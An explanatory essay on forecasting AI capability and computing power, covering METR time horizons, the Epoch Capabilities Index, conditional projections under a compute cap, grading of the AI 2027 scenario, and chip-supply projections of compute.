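# Long-range forecasts of AI capability and computing power under hypothetical interventions

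## What does it mean to forecast AI progress under a hypothetical intervention?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date and how much computing power developers will have to build them. Some forecasts look a few months ahead, such as what the best AI model will score on a given test in six months. Others look five to fifteen years ahead and attach a condition, such as what AI could do in 2035 if governments capped the computing power for training any one model in 2028. Anyone can check the first forecast after six months, but the second may never be checked because governments may not impose the cap. If they do, nobody will be able to observe what AI could have done in 2035 without it.

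A cap like this is an intervention, a deliberate change that someone imposes on an input or a rule of AI development. By late 2026 AI companies were discussing interventions on their own work. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a long-run record of how well its models predict text, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents that measure as a basis for shared safety standards. According to Kaplan (2026), writing for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki proposes that each company adopt limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. To judge such a plan, people need to estimate what it would change, which requires a baseline, the path they would project without it.

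### Measuring compute and capability

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model's training compute is the amount used to train it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also credited many of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms and not only to more compute.

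Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Forecasters often fold it together with compute into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference year

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and another with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. By 2026, its methods can reproduce the 2024 model with a tenth of the compute. Relative to 2024, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ × 10 = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about how much someone using 2024 methods would have needed to match it.

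If training compute were frozen at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP while methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow ninefold in two years, to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on training compute therefore does not cap capability. How much it slows capability depends heavily on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate under the cap. They might not, because researchers also need compute for experiments to test new methods.

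A weakness of effective compute is that its definition relies on "the same capability", and someone has to choose how to measure that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They add that the idea that a single number, training compute, determines capability looks increasingly doubtful.

The obvious way to measure AI capability is with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. But AI models soon solve nearly everything on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the new one can't be compared with scores on the old. This is a minor problem when forecasting next year's scores, but it makes benchmarks unusable for forecasting 2035. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can forecast scores on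 tests that nobody has written yet. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

The first is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few harder ones that could establish an upper bound. Lee also notes that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work.

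The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score with a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method places benchmarks by difficulty and AI models by ability on one scale, so a model can get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic computes its own version, partly from internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

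### Forecasts and conditional projections

People who write about the future of AI use "forecast", "projection", "prediction" and "scenario" loosely. Epidemiologists did too in the early months of COVID-19, and the confusion pushed them towards stricter terms. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, a 2023 preprint by Runge, Shea and colleagues, distinguishes forecasts from scenario projections. A forecast states unconditionally what its maker expects, ideally with probabilities. A scenario projection states what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without estimating how likely those conditions are. We call scenario projections "conditional projections" here.

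The two differ in most practical respects.

| | Short-range forecast | Long-range conditional projection |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Weeks to about a year | Roughly five to fifteen years |
| Input | Past scores, release dates, training compute | A stated condition, plus assumptions about what drives progress |
| Output | A score or a date, with its probability | A path or a milestone date under the condition, set beside a baseline |
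| Use | Preparing for what is coming | Comparing policies before anyone adopts them |
| Test | Comparison with the outcome | No direct test unless the condition comes about |

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the first kind. It backtests six methods for predicting benchmark scores from inputs such as compute or release date, applying each method to older data and comparing its predictions with known results. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is an example of the second kind. It considers what Chinese companies would do if the United States restricted its own companies' compute. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind now, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Past data cannot confirm the second estimate,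 because Chinese companies have been following American work all along.

The columns describe tendencies. Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024), in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, say epidemic forecasts cover less than a month and projections cover the medium to long term, but they grant that the line is not clear-cut because every model rests on assumptions. A forecaster who predicts next spring's top ECI score is presumably assuming that no war closes the main chip factories. The prediction is still a forecast because the number is supposed to account for the chance of such a war.

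A forecaster can build a forecast from conditional projections by weighting each one by the probability of its condition. For example, she might forecast whether the Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2030. This is the AI Futures Project's milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. If she puts the chance of a compute cap in 2028 at 25%, and gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving in time with the cap and 54% without it, her forecast is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 54% = 53%.

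Runge and colleagues accept that scenario projections can be combined into a forecast if the scenarios together cover the whole range of uncertainty and each has a probability. Projections seldom meet these conditions. They reviewed 17 rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which pooled the work of several modelling teams, and found that the Hub had designed none of them to be combined into a forecast. In December 2020, for example, the Hub projected the epidemic without vaccination, although regulators had approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Nobody expected that future, so the scenario could hardly have been given much probability. The modellers included it so that they could estimate the benefit of vaccination by comparing the epidemic with and without it.

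Runge and colleagues also distinguish interventions, which some decision maker controls at least in part, from uncertainties, which no decision maker controls. The same factor can be either, depending on the audience. A vaccine recommendation is an intervention for a national health agency but an uncertainty for a hospital. Similarly, a limit on American compute is an intervention for the US government but an uncertainty for a laboratory in Beijing, whose reaction is an uncertainty for the US government. Forecasters who project AI progress "under a compute cap" therefore need to specify who imposes the cap and what everyone else does.

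### Observing a condition and imposing it

The small gap between our forecaster's figures, 50% with a cap and 54% without, does not show that a cap would have little effect, because "if the cap comes" has two meanings.

A forecast of AI progress under a hypothetical intervention can mean two things. The first is what a forecaster would expect if she learned in 2028 that governments had capped training compute. She would also learn something about the conditions that led to the cap, since governments probably acted because AI was advancing fast enough to alarm them. The second is what she would expect if someone imposed the cap regardless of the state of AI. The cap would then be no evidence about how fast AI had been advancing, so she should change her mind only about what follows from the cap.

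Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one observes X. They write the second as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X, using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here Y is the arrival of the Automated Coder by the end of 2030 and X is the cap.

The forecaster's numbers can hide a large effect. Say she thinks progress up to 2028 is equally likely to be fast or slow. Governments would impose a cap with a probability of 40% after fast progress and 10% after slow. Her chances for the Automated Coder are these:

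| Progress up to 2028 | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 60% |
| Slow | 30% | 10% |

In a set of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, 500 are fast and 500 are slow. Governments cap compute in 200 of the fast worlds and 50 of the slow ones. The Automated Coder arrives in 125 of the 250 capped worlds (120 fast and 5 slow), or 50%. It arrives in 405 of the 750 uncapped worlds (270 fast and 135 slow), or 54%. These are the figures she started from.

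If all 1,000 worlds have the cap, the Automated Coder arrives in 300 fast worlds and 50 slow ones, or 35%. If no world has the cap, it arrives in 450 fast worlds and 150 slow ones, or 60%. The cap therefore lowers the chance by 25 percentage points. The rates in the originally capped and uncapped worlds differ by only 4 points, because four-fifths of the capped worlds were already fast.

Both pairs of numbers are valid. She needs the observed pair for an overall forecast because it reflects when governments would act, while an official deciding whether to impose the cap needs the other pair.

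Forecasters routinely and properly condition on observations. The AI Futures Project has a computer model that simulates many possible courses of AI development under varying assumptions. In autumn 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then kept only the simulated courses that matched this factor in November 2026. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI) was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

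Filtering the courses in this way gives P(Y | X). The courses that remain differ from the rest in whatever assumptions produce fast acceleration, which is useful here because the aim was to learn which assumptions fit. Studying a compute cap would instead require keeping every course and changing the compute in each.

### What the AI Futures Project's dates assumed

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about what its dates for the Automated Coder and later milestones meant. They could have been predictions of when the milestones would actually appear, accounting for the chance of government action, or they could have assumed that nobody slowed AI down. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the project's supplementary materials had implied the first, but that in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed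 the second. They settled on dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than trying to estimate the likelihood of various slowdowns.

On that condition, the median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. In the terms above, these are conditional projections, although they look like forecasts. Someone who thinks a substantial slowdown is likely should expect the milestone later than any of these dates, but can still agree with the three about the technology.

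The ambiguity also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028. The change to November 2027 brought it about half a year closer. A reader cannot tell from the two dates alone how much of the change came from new evidence and how much, if any, came from settling what the date was conditional on.

"As fast as is technically feasible" also leaves some room for interpretation. The November update says "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and a collapse in investment would arguably satisfy that condition but violate the August one. Either condition can also be treated as observed or as imposed. Observing that nobody slowed AI down is some evidence that AI gave less cause for alarm, which is why the invented forecaster gave 54% when the absence of a cap was observed and 60% when it was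 imposed. The project's dates seem closer to forecasts under an imposed condition, since its model is based on compute and research labour, not on how governments react.

Conditions like these are easy to leave out. The November update states in its full title that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027, but it gives the assumption of no slowdown only in the text. Responding to the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that if nobody acts to slow AI down, he would be surprised not to see something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He says separately that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines.

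In its November publication, the AI Futures Project calls for a pause across the industry and then an international agreement, and its dates are a large part of the case for both. Gerlee and colleagues describe the same use of projections in the spring of 2020, when governments showed the public what would happen to hospitals without social distancing in order to persuade people to keep their distance. If the public complied, the projected crisis did not arrive, and the projection had served its purpose. If the AI Futures Project likewise persuades its readers, the developments it projects for 2027 will not happen then, and their absence will not show whether the group was right about how fast AI could have progressed.

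## How are short-range forecasts of AI progress made and checked?

Most short-range forecasts of AI progress extend a trend. A forecaster chooses a measure of capability, fits a line to its past values, extends the line to a later date and states the uncertainty. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which METR uses in safety assessments. In its late-2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR relied partly on this trend to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months.

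### Extending the time-horizon trend

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives an AI model six attempts at each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success.

The forecaster plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. Because horizons have grown from seconds to hours, she plots their logarithm. On that scale, anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line:

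log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t / D

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time in days. Fitting the line means choosing the H₀ and D that bring it closest to the points. In its original March 2025 study, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, so METR also tried other kinds of growth. Linear growth fitted the data much worse, as did hyperbolic growth, in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. METR decided against a logistic trend, which would level off at a ceiling, because the data showed no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

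The forecaster extends the line with H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed and D is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's current tasks. The end of 2026 is about 400 days after that release, or 2.04 doublings of 196 days each (the more exact figure behind "seven months"). The forecast horizon is therefore 320 × 2^2.04 ≈ 1,300 minutes, or about 22 hours.

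She still has to state the error. METR's interval for the original doubling time is 162 to 223 days, which would put the horizon between 18 and 30 hours. But this range leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of which years to fit. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. The last column below applies the formula to each doubling time.

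| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 120 hours |

The shorter windows are more relevant if something about AI development changed around 2023 or 2024, but they contain fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, accepts that the pace had risen to about tenfold a year but expects it to fall again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies were rapidly shifting compute towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that the resulting boost would fade once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of their spending. This causal explanation may be right, but the fitted line provides no evidence for or against it.

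The choice also matters for long-range dates. After METR's revision, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and published the new date in April.

Forecasters often compromise between long-run and recent trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes doing this in a forecast she made on 14 January. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, with about ten months of the forecast period left, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

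Some trends fail faster than that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of the time horizon for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had made a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and had estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 figure. An error estimate based on how far past models scatter around a trend line does not account for a model that departs from the trend altogether.

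### Extending the ECI

Forecasters can extrapolate the Epoch Capabilities Index without taking its logarithm, because they treat each tenfold increase in effective compute as adding a roughly constant number of points. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the top score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the top score would reach about 168 or 169 in February 2027.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's 131-day doubling time for the 50% horizon. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons for models too capable for METR's tasks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied it to Anthropic's version of the index and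 estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models.

Anthropic's version also shows a recent increase in slope. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends on which models are included in the fit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models make that reading untenable. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic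 in October 2026* (2026).

### When the measure wears out

Cotra's forecast might never be scored reliably, because METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its published horizons and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. All three extrapolations in the table above exceed 16 hours.

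On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. So "the time horizon in 2027" could mean quite different things for work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

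The human task times behind METR's horizons are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR treats the human times. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected if every human time is too long by the same factor, since the whole trend line then shifts up without getting steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

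Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the slope. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was at 40 minutes by Lee's estimate. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect how little difficulty rises over this range.

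An accurate benchmark forecast can still be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours for this work, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The gap looks even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

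These comparisons are rough, since METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider would often need much less time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of people is small and biased. That seems too strong, given that OpenAI's success rates on real tasks are also rising quickly. But the criticism is a good reason to describe a forecast as one of METR's measure rather than of "AI ability".

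### Testing a forecast on data it has not seen

A curve that fits past data well may still predict badly, especially if the forecaster tried several curves and kept the one that fit best. Forecasters therefore set aside some data, fit the curve to the rest and check it against the data they set aside. Pimpale and colleagues tested their six methods this way. Any published trend can also be checked against data that arrives later.

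METR's original trend is one example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was among the last models in the original data. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, so a doubling time of 196 days implies a horizon about 2.6 times as long. Horizons below are in minutes, with METR's intervals in brackets.

| Task set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Predicted for Opus 4.5 | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
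| Original | 56 | 147 | 289 (110–1,268) |
| Enlarged | 60 | 158 | 320 (170–729) |

The prediction falls inside the interval for the original tasks and just outside the interval for the enlarged set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon is also uncertain, so this is at most weak evidence that growth had sped up. The 131-day trend would have predicted about 250 minutes, which is well inside both intervals. But this match is little evidence for the trend, because METR had already used Opus 4.5 to fit it.

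Cross-validation repeats this procedure many times within one dataset, leaving out a different part each time. Fithian used it to compare ways of estimating horizons, and his estimates predicted the omitted results better than METR's did. This tests how well a horizon summarises a model's results, but it can't show that the trend will continue next year.

Checking forecasts that state probabilities also requires a scoring rule, most commonly the Brier score. Each yes-or-no question is given an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

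The rule is "proper", which means forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she expects 0.30.

As an example, take three questions from a survey that the website AI Digest ran on what would happen in AI during 2025. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians score

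(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This score is slightly worse than answering 50% every time would earn, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. If OpenAI had left the second level unchanged, the score would have been 0.12.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

The rest of the survey is more informative. AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and analysed the survey with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the forecasters reported professional or academic experience in AI, most of them with five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group therefore expected faster AI progress than nearly any other.

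| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
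| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good. Two were almost exact, and only the Cybench median was off by much more than ten percentage points. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Others didn't extrapolate existing trends and just expected the benchmark to be hard.

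This evidence is limited. The median of several hundred answers cancels many individual errors, so it is a poor measure of how well a typical respondent did. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests. The outcomes were also a little uncertain, because the RE-Bench result came from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

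Forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected public concern to be about three times what it was. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, from August 2024. The year-end total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the year-end figure gives only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for these questions than for benchmarks.

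### Grading AI 2027

A scenario is harder to score than a list of questions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI progress month by month from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI far exceeds human ability. The scenario predicts many quantities for specific dates, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares them with what happened.

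The AI Futures Project checks its April 2025 scenario by giving each quantity a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means the quantity is changing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it is changing half as fast. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, after about two months, but OpenAI reached it in October, after about six, which gives a pace of roughly a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

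The project then grouped the quantities into categories such as compute, benchmarks and revenue, and averaged across the categories. In February 2026 this gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method, and the project summarised the result as about 65%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The purpose of the figure is to correct later dates. The project describes the procedure as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then stretching or compressing the rest:

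adjusted date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding at the start of 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year. These dates are 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the period to between December 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower future growth in training compute and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

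The correction makes sense if the scenario has the right events in the right order and only the speed is wrong. The scenario's authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A pace below 1 is therefore partly what they expected, and less of a failure than it might appear.

In August the project graded the scenario again and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match a 75% pace put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a 60% pace put it in early 2028. Kokotajlo took the mid-2027 result as support for his own forecast date, which he then moved one month earlier.

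People grading their own scenario make many choices after they know the results, and those choices can change the result. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which the project considered less informative than measures of capability. METR's 80% time horizon was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the project's 2025 model, but 0.66 times when compared with the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. In August the project dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had predicted 85% and the best model reached 74.5%. Removing a slow item like this raises the average even if AI is progressing no faster.

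None of these choices looks dishonest, and in February the project chose the less flattering average. Still, a reader can't tell how much of the change from 65% to 70–90% reflects faster progress. That would be much clearer if outside graders had fixed the list, the measurements and the averaging rule in advance. The AI Digest survey came closer to this standard because it set its questions before anyone knew the answers, though the AI Futures Project also helped write up that analysis.

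Even a fair grade can change as new evidence arrives. In February the project considered AI's contribution to research behind schedule. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that it was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. If METR is right, the Brier score for that one forecast is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and only part of that is due to AI.

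### A good forecast without causes

The formula for the time-horizon trend contains a starting value, a doubling time and the date, but not compute. If governments froze training compute tomorrow, the formula's forecast for next December would not change. The formula has worked fairly well because compute and research staff have kept growing and methods have kept improving, and next year's forecast will probably be reasonably accurate if that continues.

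For the same reason, one-year accuracy does little to distinguish between forecasters who disagree about the longer run. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A curve fitted to Anthropic's scores doesn't show why they began rising faster. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and thinks that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up by October 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, but leave open how much came from AI. A forecaster extending Anthropic's scores by three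 months gets the same number under either explanation, but an official considering a compute cap needs to decide between them. If AI systems are doing much of the research, progress might continue for some time with training runs frozen, as long as companies could still run those systems. If spending is the main cause, progress would probably slow soon after spending did. Spending and AI's help with research have been rising at the same time, so the official can't tell from the scores alone which outcome to expect.

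## How far ahead can the supply of compute be projected?

To work out what a cap on compute would change, an official first has to estimate how much compute developers would have without one. Forecasters build this baseline either by splitting past growth in training compute into factors and projecting each one forward, or by estimating how much compute the necessary factories, power plants and money can deliver.

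### Extending each factor

A model's training compute depends on how much hardware its developer uses and for how long:

training compute = spending on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of training run

The first two terms multiplied together give the speed of the whole cluster, which forecasters can also write as number of chips × speed per chip. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan quotes Epoch AI's figures for leading models since 2018 in this form. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7, speed per chip by 1.4 and run length by 1.5, which gives overall growth of about 3.6 times a year.

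Cluster speed alone grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (1.7 × 1.4). Speed per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so if that rate held for the whole period, spending on chips must have grown by about 60% a year.

Splitting the trend into factors is useful because they won't all keep growing for equally long. Training run length should stop growing first. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days in 2022, and if runs got 1.5 times longer every year, they would last about two years by 2027. Few companies would wait that long for a model while methods and chips improved. If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 3.6 to 2.4 times a year. Over ten years, this lowers the projection by a factor of 58.

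The method's accuracy depends on the growth rates that go into it. Heffernan also quotes an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The factors above give only 3.6-fold growth a year, presumably because they cover other years and models. Over ten years, this difference compounds to a factor of about 30.

### Working up from the chip factories

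In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) used the supply method for the AI 2027 scenario and counted chips in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024.

Dean looked for the slowest step in making AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints circuits on silicon wafers, but AI chips took up at most 3% of its two most advanced production lines in 2023, so wafers would not be a constraint for several years. The tighter limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives growth in chip production of about 1.65 times a year. Performance per unit of silicon area also increases about 1.35 times a year, so total computing power grows by 1.65 × 1.35, or roughly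 2.25 times a year.

On these assumptions, the world's stock rises from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. After that, Dean expects wafers to become the bottleneck and growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25 times a year. Extrapolating the trend would miss this slowdown, because there is no sign of it in the data up to 2025.

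We can check parts of the forecast against later estimates. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the Chinese share is from Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
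| China's share of AI compute | About 12% | About 10% of the total since 2022 |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

(The 1.6 million applies Dean's growth rate of 3.4 times a year for the leading company to his figure of 460,000 for OpenAI at the end of 2024.)

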